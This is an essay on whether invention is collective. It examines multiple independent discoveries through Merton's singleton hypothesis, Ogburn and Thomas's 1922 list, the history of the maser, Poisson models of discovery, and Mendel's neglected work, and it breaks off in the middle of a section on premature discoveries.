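# Innovation as recombination in social networks, and the evidence from multiple independent discovery

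## What it means to say that invention is collective

The collective view of invention holds that new ideas and devices come mostly from recombining ideas that already circulate among people who learn from one another, and only secondarily from exceptional individuals. The older view, Thomas Carlyle's "Great Man" theory of history applied to technology, credits Edison with the light bulb, Gutenberg with the printing press and Newton with calculus. But *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) cites a count of at least 22 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison and his rival Joseph Swan. The paper also argues that Gutenberg mainly popularised techniques that were already available to printers. Leibniz, like Newton, arrived at calculus.

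The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science holds thousands of cases like that of calculus, which he called multiples. A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently, even if they make it years apart. Sociologists had been collecting such cases since at least 1922, when William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. A singleton is a discovery or invention with only one known independent discoverer, but there may be only one because publication stopped everyone else from looking. In a 1961 passage quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the cases that need special explanation.

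Two discoveries are independent, in the sense used here, if neither party learned the result from the other before reaching it, even if they shared a background. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that both had read Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and that both had travelled widely among islands. On the collective view, this shared background explains why they made the same discovery. It is hard to rule out afterwards that one party in such a case learned the result itself from the other, which would mean the discoveries were not independent.

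Recombination means making a new idea by joining ideas or parts that already exist. Muthukrishna and Henrich use the term "collective brain" for a population of people who learn from one another, viewed as the unit that innovates. They argue that an innovation no more depends on a particular genius than a thought depends on a particular neuron. Besides recombination, they name two other sources of new ideas, lucky accidents and small improvements.

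*Not by transmission alone*, a paper on cultural evolution, uses "invention" for the appearance of a new behaviour or artefact and "innovation" for its wide spread through a group. Innovation in this sense is collective by definition, because spread is social. The question worth debating is whether invention is collective too, and much of the evidence about who popularised what does not bear on that question.

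### Three separate claims

Calling invention collective may mean that new ideas are combinations of old ones, that the rate of innovation depends on how many people there are and how well they are connected, or that any particular inventor was replaceable. Writers on the subject easily slip from one of these claims to another, but different evidence bears on each.

According to the recombination claim, new ideas are made from older ones. Researchers can test this by taking inventions apart and tracing where the pieces came from. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite studies that did so for portable radios and bicycles, using the family-tree methods of evolutionary biology. The studies found that later designs combined components from different earlier ones. But almost anything counts as a combination if its parts are defined narrowly enough, so the claim has content only if it excludes something.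 Accidental discoveries are the most obvious possible exceptions. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when some rubber touched a hot stove and toughened instead of melting, so he learned from an accident rather than by combining two older ideas. Muthukrishna and Henrich reasonably reply that Goodyear already knew of the rubber industry's difficulties through the Roxbury India Rubber Company, and so could recognise that the accident was valuable. But this shows only that the discovery depended on prior knowledge, which is a weaker claim than that it was made from prior ideas.

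The population claim concerns a rate, so the history of a single invention can't test it. Testing it requires comparing groups of different size and connection, such as islands, cities, or teams in a laboratory. Kline and Boyd, whose work Muthukrishna and Henrich cite, found that islands in Oceania with more people and more contact with other islands had more tools and more complex ones. Correlations like this don't establish cause. A large city may produce many patents because its inhabitants learn from one another, or because inventive people move there.

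Replaceability is the counterfactual claim that somebody else would have made the invention if this inventor had never lived. Multiples are the natural evidence for it, since in a multiple somebody else did. Merton accepted this inference, but with a limit that later writers have often left out. He wrote that we know the names of the scientists who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. So we do not know how many people, and of what ability, are needed to make a solution likely within a given time, and if too few are working on the problem, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable". Replaceability also comes in degrees, since an inventor whose substitute would appear within a month is more replaceable than one whose substitute would take a century.

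One of these claims can hold while the others fail. Suppose that every invention in some country joins two old ideas, but only one scholar there has the patience to read across fields. Everything she invents is a recombination. Yet doubling the population, or introducing its members to one another, would add no inventions, and if she died young, nobody else would make the combinations.

If inventions came from accidents, each so odd that it would never happen twice, a larger population would still have more of them, and one whose members watched each other closely would lose fewer. The rate of invention would therefore rise with population size and contact, even though nobody recombined ideas and no inventor could be replaced by another. In Henrich's 2004 model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find, mostly fall short, and occasionally do better by luck. A larger pool of learners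 produces lucky improvements more often, without anyone combining ideas. Even the Great Man theory predicts more invention in larger populations, if geniuses are born at a fixed rate per million births.

A bright comet gives the remaining case. Anyone who looks up will find it, so no particular discoverer matters. Yet finding it joins no two ideas, and a thousand more watchers produce a thousand more reports of one comet. There is in fact some tension between replaceability and the population claim. The more replaceable researchers are, the more of an extra researcher's work is duplication of effort, meaning research that repeats what others are finding. (Merton did not think all such duplication wasteful. Several attempts on a hard problem make it likelier that anyone solves it, and a result that two people announce has a better chance of being noticed.)

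The comet example also shows why multiples are weaker evidence for recombination than they appear. Muthukrishna and Henrich rightly argue that we should expect simultaneous discoveries if people exposed to the same cultural elements combine them in the same way, but we should expect simultaneous discoveries of comets too. A multiple supports recombination only when the shared parts have been traced, as they have in Darwin's and Wallace's reading. Muthukrishna and Henrich concede that the data needed to do this are missing in most cases.

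### The maser

Historians can trace the parts of the maser, a device that amplifies or generates microwaves and the direct ancestor of the laser. One was stimulated emission. Einstein proposed in 1916–17 that radiation of the right wavelength can prompt an atom or molecule with extra energy to release that energy as more radiation of the same wavelength. The other was the feedback oscillator from radio engineering, a circuit that sustains itself by returning some of its output to its input. Lee De Forest developed one from a vacuum tube in 1912. The first maser ran in 1954.

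A physical obstacle accounts for some of that interval. In ordinary matter most molecules are in their lowest energy state and absorb radiation, so a beam comes out weaker than it went in. Amplification requires a population inversion, in which excited molecules outnumber the others. *Laser physics* (Lamb, Schleich and colleagues, 1999) recounts several times when physicists came near the idea, though none of this work led to a device. Richard Tolman noted in 1924 that excited molecules could reinforce a beam, but judged the effect negligible in the usual experiments. Rudolf Ladenburg measured a related effect in neon, and V. A. Fabrikant discussed inversion in a Soviet thesis of 1940.

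Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, had designed radar bombing systems during the Second World War. In 1950 the Office of Naval Research asked him to form a committee on generating millimetre waves, for which the usual tubes were too hard to build and cool. On the morning of the committee's meeting in Washington on 26 April 1951, he was sitting on a park bench when he saw a way round the problem. The historian Joan Lisa Bromberg, in *Amazing Light*, published in Invention & Technology, lists what he had to work with. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound at Harvard had produced a population inversion in a crystal the year before, with no practical use in mind. From radar work, Townes knew about oscillators that amplify by feedback. He combined the two using a resonant cavity, a metal chamber sized so that microwaves reflect back and forth in step, stimulating further emission on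 each pass. To get the inversion, he planned to send a beam of ammonia through an uneven electric field, which would push the low-energy molecules aside and let the excited ones continue into the cavity. By April 1954 his student James Gordon had the apparatus oscillating at a power of about a hundredth of a microwatt.

*Bright Idea*, an online exhibit by the American Institute of Physics, claims that scientists in the 1930s could have built a laser, since they had the theory and the optical techniques, but that nothing brought the two together. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to a division between professions. Engineers understood oscillators intuitively, but few of them understood stimulated emission, while physicists thought in terms of photons and were unfamiliar with the engineers' side of the subject. According to Bromberg's history, wartime radar research ended this division by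 forcing physicists to learn the tools of electrical engineering, and the government afterwards sold them the surplus equipment cheaply.

The full delay should not be counted, because one of the parts may not have been available at the start. In *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, the laser engineer Siegman (2006) asked whether Einstein, or any physicist of his day, would have had the concept of coherent amplification or of feedback, when vacuum tubes were barely in use and radio ran on spark gaps. A theory of De Forest's oscillator came only in 1921. If Siegman's doubt is right, both parts were available to combine only from the 1920s or 1930s, which still leaves a delay of about two decades.

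The maser is about as good as a single case can be for the recombination claim, because its parts can be identified, dated and attributed. It is weaker evidence for the population claim, since it suggests that connections between people matter but doesn't show whether the number of people does. There were already plenty of physicists and engineers before the war, but afterwards more people knew both trades. Conclusions about rates would require many such cases, including ones where fields mixed and nothing came of it.

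The evidence on whether Townes was replaceable is good but imperfect. Lamb and colleagues report that the general idea of the maser occurred at about the same time to three groups working on microwave spectroscopy: Townes's, Joseph Weber's in Maryland, and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov's in Moscow. Weber's history is close to a controlled comparison. He had worked against enemy radar as a Navy engineer, and when he met stimulated emission in a quantum mechanics class, he saw at once that it could drive an amplifier. But he wanted only to amplify waves, not generate them, so he saw no need for a cavity, calculated that the effect would be tiny, and dropped the idea. The Moscow physicists built a maser in 1955. This suggests that without Townes the maser would have arrived perhaps a year later, but Columbia had published its result by then, so we can't tell from the date how quickly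 Basov and Prokhorov would have finished unaided.

The laser, which applies the same principle to visible light, shows how hard it can be to tell whether inventors worked independently. In October 1957 Townes discussed methods of exciting thallium vapour with Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia. Alarmed that Townes was thinking along the same lines, Gould wrote down a design and had it notarised on 13 November. Nobody can now establish how much he took from Townes, but his notes already included a tube with a mirror at each end, a design that Townes and his collaborator Arthur Schawlow reached only early the next year.

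### The case for rare individuals

The rival view is that some people see what others with the same materials do not. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Muthukrishna and Henrich quote as an opponent, describes a complex new idea as arising when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Nobody in this dispute denies that individuals do the thinking, and Merton said so outright. They disagree about how much it matters which individuals do it.

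The maser is some evidence for this side. Townes's committee of specialists had spent about eighteen months visiting laboratories and surveying every known method, and had found nothing promising. All of them had access to the same parts, and Townes put them together. After he had worked on the maser for two years, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, both Nobel laureates and the past and current heads of his department, told him to stop wasting money. Townes had tenure and carried on, and the maser worked about three months later. This story comes from Townes, who co-wrote the article by Lamb and colleagues, so it calls for some caution. But the pattern recurs with the laser. Schawlow had ruled out pink ruby as a material, and a published measurement appeared to confirm his view. Theodore Maiman distrusted the measurement, made his own, and in 1960 built the first laser out of pink ruby.

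However, *The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg, 1988) counts five kinds of laser in operation by the end of that year. Maiman was therefore replaceable within months, but I would not extend that conclusion to Schawlow and Townes.

The teams that built those lasers worked after the two published their theory in December 1958. The five devices therefore show that many people could build a laser once they knew how one might work, but they are much weaker evidence about who else would have worked out the theory.

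Three kinds of finding would favour the rival view. The first is a large stock of important singletons, above all on problems that many able people were attacking with the same knowledge. The second is a long gap between the time when many people held all the parts of an invention and the time when somebody joined them. The maser's gap does not clearly qualify, because few people held both parts before the war and three groups had the idea within a few years of it. The third is enormous differences in what people invent despite equal exposure to ideas. That would contradict Muthukrishna, who allows in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) that raw skill varies, but says that exposure to new and different ideas is what predicts the difference between Steve Jobs and an ordinary person.

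Merton thought that the two sides were opposed only in their extreme forms. A scientific genius, he argued, is someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, but it would have taken "a considerable array" of others to make them all. His evidence was that undoubted geniuses took part in many multiples. On this account, others would eventually have made each of Townes's or Newton's discoveries, but it remains unclear how many people that would have taken and how long they would have needed.

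The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how far a single AI system, more capable than any human being, could out-invent all of human civilization. The answer depends on how much of invention comes from the ability of one mind and how much comes from many different minds exchanging what they find.

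## Counting simultaneous discoveries and modelling them as chance, 1917 to 1983

In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber published "The Superorganic", which argued that civilisation develops according to an order of its own that individuals do little to change. Much of his evidence came from discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently at about the same time. He wrote that the "whole history of inventions is one endless chain of parallel instances". Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers describing a telephone within hours of each other. Louis-Paul Cailletet and Raoul Pictet both liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each predicted the planet Neptune.

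His last example was the South Pole, which nobody had reached until two expeditions did in the same summer. It is a poor example for the same reason that a comet is. Also, Robert Scott knew that Roald Amundsen was trying to get there.

Merton listed Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had noticed such coincidences before Kroeber, and traced the main ingredients of the idea to Francis Bacon. He joked that the hypothesis was confirmed by its own history, since people kept rediscovering it. But these men were well read and may have picked up the idea from one another, and in many of the cases the discoverers may have done the same.

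### The list of 1922

In their 1922 article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions, each with the names of the people who had a claim to it and usually the dates. They compiled the list from published histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention, so it covers mostly the last few centuries and whatever historians had thought worth recording. Sixteen entries come from astronomy, and only thirteen are practical mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine and the reaper.

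Ogburn and Thomas were open about their judgments. They usually left out cases where one person's contribution was much less complete than another's. For example, they dropped the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed very different things. But they kept the nebular hypothesis, the theory that the solar system condensed from a cloud, although Laplace had worked it out in far more scientific detail than Kant. They put question marks beside doubtful dates and names, and wrote "claimed by" for cases still in dispute, such as the telescope and the steamboat.

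Many of the entries are not simultaneous. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about eighteen centuries later. It also counts Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity as one multiple with the work of three botanists who reached some of the same results in 1900.

Ninety entries have two claimants, 36 have three, nine have four, seven have five, and six have more than five. The telescope has the most, with nine. These numbers depend heavily on how hard the compilers looked. They found only two claimants for the incandescent lamp, from 1838 and 1846, though at least 22 people made such lamps before Edison and Swan.

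Ogburn argued that inventions are inevitable by comparing two causes of invention, inherited mental ability and the stock of existing culture. He accepted that inventors are abler than most people, but he thought the distribution of ability could stay the same for a very long time. If it does, ability cannot explain why an invention appears in one century and not another. The stock of culture changes a great deal and limits what anyone can make. Even the cleverest person could not have built a streetcar from the materials of the last ice age. Need is not enough either, since parents in early societies needed ways to keep their babies alive at least as urgently as modern parents do, but did not find them.

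He added that the new part of an invention is often small compared with the old. In the telegraph, the batteries, coils and circuits were already known, and the sounder and the code had predecessors in the electric bell and the alphabet. This is an early statement of the recombination claim. If the parts are widely known and every generation has its share of able people, several of them should combine the same parts. The list was meant to show that this happens. Ogburn thought it highly likely that, once boats and steam engines existed, someone would build a steamboat.

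He was much less sure about the wheel, which he believed people had invented in only one place. Rolling logs and domesticated animals were evidently not enough to produce it, and he could not say what else was needed. He suggested that "chance" is a name for conditions we haven't identified. That may be so, but it makes the claim that inventions are inevitable very hard to refute, because one can always explain a late invention by supposing that some unknown condition had been missing.

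### Merton's case that singletons are interrupted multiples

Such a list can't show what share of discoveries would have happened without their discoverers, because its compilers looked for multiples and did not count singletons. Ogburn anticipated this objection. He granted that someone could draw up a striking list of inventions made only once, but thought it would mean little, because nobody has reason to reinvent what is already widely known.

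Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, turned this reply into a hypothesis. He argued, based on 264 multiples he had studied in detail, that most singletons would have become multiples if publication had not stopped others from making the same discovery.

Some of the evidence comes from unpublished results. According to the University of Turku account of Merton's argument, Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries. Further evidence comes from researchers who gave up. *Convergence*, a chapter in Kevin Kelly's popular book *What Technology Wants* (2010), quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard as saying that he would drop a set of questions when he saw that several others had begun to pursue the same line. The work he abandoned would never appear in a list of multiples.

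Merton also pointed out that scientists hurry into print and fight over priority, which would make little sense if nobody else was likely to make the same discovery. The historian of science John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments, but it shows only that scientists think the risk is worth guarding against. Even a small risk can be worth guarding against, as when people insure their houses against fire although very few burn down, and a scientist who loses priority may lose most of the credit for years of work.

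Surveys give a better idea of how likely scientists are to be anticipated. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether others had ever anticipated their research. According to *Convergence*, 46 per cent said that it had happened once or twice and another 16 per cent said three times or more. Jerry Gaston got similar answers from 203 high-energy physicists in Britain. These figures show that multiples are a normal part of research. But an academic may write dozens of papers in a career, so someone who has been anticipated once or twice has still published most of their work without this happening. Merton would reply that their publications led rivals to abandon the same work, and we cannot tell from the survey whether he is right.

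His hypothesis is difficult to test because any singleton can be explained by saying that its publication stopped others from making the same discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes him calling it "apparently incorrigible". The informative cases are those in which publication had no such effect, because the discoverer kept quiet or nobody read the paper.

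His account of genius is easier to check. If a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, then great scientists should take part in many multiples, each time with different co-discoverers. According to *Convergence*, the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found more generally that scientists with longer encyclopedia entries had taken part in more multiples.

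This fits what Merton said, but we should also expect it if great scientists make more discoveries. Suppose that one discovery in five has a second discoverer, whoever makes it. Someone with 150 discoveries would have about 30 multiples, and someone with five would have one. The count is also biased towards famous scientists, because historians read the notebooks of people like Cavendish and Gauss but rarely those of anybody else. To show that geniuses are replaceable, one would need to know what share of their discoveries others duplicated, and whether that share includes the most important ones.

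*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports a broader complaint from critics, who say that discussions of multiples overlook the nature of creativity and the particular training, focus and passion that creative people bring to their work. Merton could accept most of this, because a discovery that takes rare gifts can still have two discoverers if two people have those gifts. The complaint becomes serious only if the gifts are so rare that often nobody else has them.

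### When two discoveries are the same

Jacob Schmookler, an economist who studied patents, objected in the 1960s that lists of multiples confuse a class of inventions with a particular invention. "Steamboat" names a class, so five people who built different steamboats did not necessarily invent the same thing.

The telephone is a good example. On 14 February 1876 Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and the same day Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice that an inventor was still working on something. Which arrived first is still in dispute. Bell's application mainly described an instrument in which the voice moves a piece of iron near an electromagnet, generating a varying current. Gray described one in which the voice moves a rod in a conducting liquid, varying the resistance in a circuit with a battery. Bell's application also had a passage on varying the resistance, and Gray's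 supporters accused Bell of taking it from Gray. The following month Bell used a liquid transmitter to send his first intelligible sentence.

Kroeber treated the telephone as one invention with two inventors, which is correct if the invention is sending speech by electricity. If the invention is a transmitter design, Bell and Gray made two. And if Gray's supporters were right, Bell's work on the part that first worked was not fully independent.

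The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn raised the same difficulty about a scientific theory, the conservation of energy. Ogburn and Thomas credit five people with discovering it between 1843 and 1847. Kuhn examined what such men had written and, in a passage that Whitty quotes, described "the rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" from which others soon put the theory together. He concluded that it was not really a simultaneous discovery. On this reading, the five had found overlapping pieces, and later physicists could see that the pieces belonged to one law.

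Research on nuclear energy during the Second World War allows a closer comparison, because secrecy kept the teams apart and each left good records. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, three American and the others in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, each worked out the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a mass of uranium will sustain a chain reaction. *Convergence* takes this as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable. But the versions differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis, and only two teams built the formula into their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory and largely ignored it. If one of those two had never existed, a team that had the formula but made little use of it would not have been much of a substitute.

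*Convergence* replies to this kind of objection by separating the general idea from its details. On this view, the electric light bulb was inevitable, but a coil of tungsten in an oval glass bulb was not. The distinction is sensible, but it makes inevitability depend on how broadly someone describes the invention. Almost any invention is a multiple if the description is broad enough, and all are singletons if it is narrow enough. Replaceability depends on whether the rival's version would have led to the same later work, and the lists have no information about that.

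The objection has less force in mathematics, where one can usually check whether two theorems are the same. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their work was published posthumously in 1712 and 1713. Whitty cites historians who looked for contact between the two traditions and judged the discoveries independent. He also reports that Kepler classified a family of tilings of the plane in 1619 and that at least three people, including an Italian entomologist, later did the same. Even in mathematics, the match can be inexact. Whitty describes Leonid Levin's result in Moscow as only "roughly equivalent" to the one Stephen Cook proved in Toronto in 1971, a founding result about how hard certain problems are for computers.

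Multiples can also go unnoticed when the same idea has different names. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* traces one such case across several sciences. In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule devised a model to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species and most contain few. Herbert Simon later devised one for the frequency of words in a book. If each occurrence of a word is treated as a species and each distinct word as a genus, Simon's model becomes Yule's with a small modification. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert arrived at Simon's model again while studying networks, and their name for it, preferential attachment, is still used. Simkin and Roychowdhury also count at least six rediscoveries of the branching process, which mathematicians had described in the nineteenth century. A compiler searching by name would have missed most of these repetitions,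 so the lists undercount multiples as well as overcount them.

### Price's apples

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a much simpler explanation of multiples in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He compared researchers to 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up into a tree with 1,000 ripe apples and grasp one at random. The apples are ideas that can now be found. Some men will have an apple to themselves, and others will grasp one that somebody else is already holding.

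The calculation is short. A given man misses a given apple with probability 1 − 1/1,000, or 0.999. The choices are independent, so all 1,000 men miss it with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.368. That leaves about 368 apples on the tree, and the men between them hold about 632 different ones. For n researchers and m ideas the general formula is

distinct finds = m × [1 − (1 − 1/m)^n], which is close to m × (1 − e^(−n/m)) when m is large.

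The formula also shows how duplication builds up. The first 100 men find about 95 different apples. The first 1,000 find 632, but another 1,000 would add only about 233, because most of them would reach for an apple that someone already holds.

We can work out in the same way how many apples have exactly k hands on them. When there are many researchers and each has only a small chance of hitting on any particular idea, the number of discoverers per idea follows the Poisson distribution:

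P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the average number of discoverers per idea. Price's tree has 1,000 men and 1,000 apples, so λ is 1. The formula gives 368 apples with no taker, 368 with one, 184 with two, 61 with three, 15 with four and three with five. About 264 apples have more than one taker, which happens to be the size of Merton's collection.

No apple in this story is special, and the men do not influence one another. Yet more than 40 per cent of the ideas found are multiples. So even a great many multiples can occur without a social force that drives several people to the same discovery.

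### Fitting the model to the lists

A list of multiples doesn't show how many ideas had one discoverer or none, but we can still estimate λ from the rest. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets equals λ/3. Merton's figures, as later analysts usually give them, are 179 doublets, 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 6 quintuplets, which leaves 11 cases with six or more discoverers. These figures make λ about 0.85 (3 × 51/179). The same calculation gives 1.2 for Ogburn and Thomas's list. Once λ is fixed, the formula predicts the number of groups of each larger size.

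| Discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson, λ = 0.85 | Price's apples, λ = 1 | Ogburn and Thomas's cases | Poisson, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 | 184 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 61 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |

The model fits small groups of discoverers well, considering how crude it is, but fits large groups badly. Merton had 11 cases with six or more discoverers, where chance alone should have produced at most one. Fitting λ to his whole table does not help much. The best value is then about 1.4, which predicts over 70 triplets where he had 51, and still only about two cases with six or more.

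Simonton extended this approach by merging Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others (1,546 cases, according to *Convergence*). He found that the number of independent discoverers per case followed a Poisson distribution, and concluded that multiples can arise by chance, without any spirit of the times that makes a discovery inevitable.

His reasoning is easiest to see if we suppose that discovery is strongly inevitable, so that each of ten people working on a problem has a 90 per cent chance of solving it. Eight or more of them will nearly always succeed. Most multiple discoveries on the lists would then have nine or ten discoverers, and doublets would hardly exist. In the real lists, doublets are by far the most common, as they should be if each researcher's chance of success is small.

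Taken at face value, the model also implies how replaceable a discoverer is. If we remove one discoverer of an idea, the chance that at least one other person finds it in the same period is 1 − e^(−λ), or about 57 per cent when λ is 0.85. Discovery by someone else in that period is therefore far from certain, though an idea that everyone misses in one period may still be found in the next.

Price's model is evidence against the belief that a ripe idea is certain to be found, but it still assumes that something has made the idea available to everyone at about the same time. In his analogy, the apples are ripe, they all hang on the same tree, and every man can reach them. These shared conditions are more or less what Ogburn meant by a cultural base.

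The model also leaves out communication. Each man picks without knowing what the others have picked, whereas real researchers stop working on a problem when they learn that someone has solved it. In 1983 Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed an alternative, the negative contagious Poisson distribution, in which each discovery lowers the chance that someone else will make it, because news of it spreads.

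This could change the conclusion completely. In a version simpler than theirs, every ripe idea is sure to be found eventually, and other researchers can make the discovery only until they hear of the first one. If Merton's list had 179 doublets, and an average of 0.57 further researchers made each discovery before the news reached them, this model would predict 51 triplets, about 10 quadruplets and between one and two quintuplets. The plain Poisson model predicts almost exactly the same numbers, but it also implies that some 490 ideas went undiscovered alongside Merton's cases, whereas the simpler version implies none. In that version, every discoverer is replaceable, and the average wait for a substitute is less than twice the time that news takes to travel. Doublets are common because publication soon stops others from making the same discovery, as Merton said.

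Simonton (1986) analysed Brannigan and Wanner's model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*. In the same year he ran six computer simulations that began from the same chance mechanism and added complications one at a time, such as researchers hearing of each other's successes and failures, or some ideas being easier to find than others. All six produced the same distribution of group sizes but different numbers of "nulltons", his word for ideas that nobody finds. A good fit to the lists therefore cannot show whether discoveries are inevitable, because that depends on how many nulltons there are, and no list includes them.

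Changes over time might help, because faster communication should shorten the gap between the first and last discoverers in a multiple. In Simonton's data, that gap does shrink over the centuries. Multiples also become more frequent, as one would expect with more researchers, whether or not news of a discovery stops others from pursuing it.

Neither the plain model nor a simple communication effect can account for the very large groups. If news of a discovery stops people from repeating it, large groups should be rarer than the Poisson formula predicts, but in both lists they are much more common. Part of the excess may arise because historians are more likely to notice a dispute among six claimants than a coincidence between two. The most likely reason is that ideas differ in how easy they are to find and in how many people are looking for them. For illustration, if there were 1,630 ordinary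 ideas with an average of 0.6 discoverers each, and 80 popular ones with an average of three, the Poisson formula would give 179 doublets, 50 triplets, 18 quadruplets, nine quintuplets and seven larger groups, which is close to Merton's table. Other mixtures would fit about as well, and work published in 2025 also found a long-tailed distribution.

Whitty illustrates such differences with examples from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving a theorem about how prime numbers are distributed, and in 1896 two people independently completed the proof. By contrast, a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks was not proved until 1998. The proof was long, relied partly on computers, and used methods that only a small and well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anyone else was about to prove it.

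In the illustrative mixture, if the discoverer of a popular idea were removed, there would be a 95 per cent chance that someone else would find it in the same period, compared with 45 per cent for an ordinary idea. A single figure for how replaceable discoverers are would therefore average over very different cases. A list of multiples will also make discoverers in general look more replaceable than they are, because popular ideas are far more likely than ordinary ones to appear on it.

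## Discoveries made once and ideas recognised late, 1961 to 2026

Merton's claim that most singletons are interrupted multiples is easiest to test on discoveries that were neglected at first. If discoveries are inevitable, someone else should soon make the neglected ones again.

In 1961, the year of Merton's paper on singletons, the sociologist Bernard Barber argued in *Science* that scientists themselves resist discoveries. Historians had already written a good deal about resistance from churches and political movements. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, listed the usual reasons for neglect. A discovery may not fit accepted knowledge, its author or place of publication may be obscure, it may offend religious or political doctrine, or it may belong to a discipline that the people who could use it do not read. Historians have used most of these reasons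 to explain the neglect of Mendel.

### Mendel's thirty-four years

Mendel was a monk in Brno, now in the Czech Republic, who crossed pea plants between 1856 and 1863. When he crossed varieties that differed in one trait, such as round and wrinkled seeds, the hybrids all resembled one parent, but about a quarter of their offspring showed the other parent's version of the trait. He explained this by proposing that each egg or pollen cell of a hybrid carries only one of the two versions, a principle biologists now call segregation.

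Mendel published his results in 1866. He obtained forty offprints, according to *Mendel and Darwin*, and sent the paper to botanists across Europe. The response did not surprise him. In a letter reproduced in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, he wrote that he had known his results were "not easily compatible with our contemporary scientific knowledge" and that, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated the experiments.

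Mendel's paper did have readers before 1900, and Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, traced the references to it. The most important was in W. O. Focke's 1881 book on plant hybrids, which cited the pea work 15 times. But Focke thought it confirmed what breeders already knew, that the descendants of hybrids tend to revert to the parent forms. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* copied Mendel's name from Focke into a list. Darwin owned Focke's book, but the pages summarising Mendel's experiments remained uncut. I. Schmalhausen does seem to have understood segregation and the ratios, which he discussed in an appendix to his master's thesis in St Petersburg in 1874.

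In the spring of 1900, the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak submitted papers announcing similar results within twelve weeks of one another. Mendel's discovery was a neglected singleton for 34 years and then became a late multiple. It supports Merton because others eventually made the same discovery. But it also shows that rediscovery can take decades, even when very few people know enough about the earlier result to be put off looking for it.

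The three may not have been fully independent of Mendel. De Vries said that he had found Mendel's paper after finishing most of his experiments, but an American botanist had sent him an article citing it in 1892, and de Vries's first announcement did not mention Mendel. Correns received that announcement on 21 April 1900 and had his own paper ready by the following evening. In his paper he noted the "strange coincidence" that de Vries used Mendel's terms for the two versions of a trait. Correns and Tschermak had read Mendel the previous winter, though both had apparently noticed the ratios by then. If de Vries did learn the law from Mendel, the rediscovery of 1900 was partly a late reading of the 1866 paper, and the number of independent rediscoverers falls to two or fewer.

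The discoveries of 1866 and 1900 may also not have been the same. Brannigan argues that Mendel was asking an older question, whether crossing can produce new species, and that Correns, who was about to lose a priority dispute to de Vries, named the law after Mendel partly to settle it. Müller-Wille (2018), in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*, reports broad agreement among historians that Mendel did not think of genes as particles in the way twentieth-century geneticists did, or state his laws as textbooks do.

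Müller-Wille also traces the sources of Mendel's approach. Mendel had learned experimental method and the mathematics of combinations under the physicist Christian Doppler in Vienna, and cell theory from the botanist Franz Unger. In Brno he belonged to a society of sheep breeders, and local breeders had been debating inheritance for decades. Each of these traditions had many followers, but Müller-Wille considers their combination in Mendel's work unprecedented and unique. Mendel's case is therefore good evidence for the recombination claim but fits less well with replaceability, because many people had access to the parts and only he is known to have combined them.

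### Discoveries ahead of their time

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent proposed calling a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. He wanted a test other than lack of impact, because otherwise "premature" would just mean "neglected".

His main example was Oswald Avery's demonstration in 1944 that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Geneticists knew of the result and discussed it, but when 20 of them wrote essays in 1950 on the first half-century of their science, only one gave it more than a passing mention. Chemists had long believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular order, which would mean it could carry no more information than starch. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of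 the units differ between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase produced new evidence for DNA in 1952, biologists accepted it almost at once.

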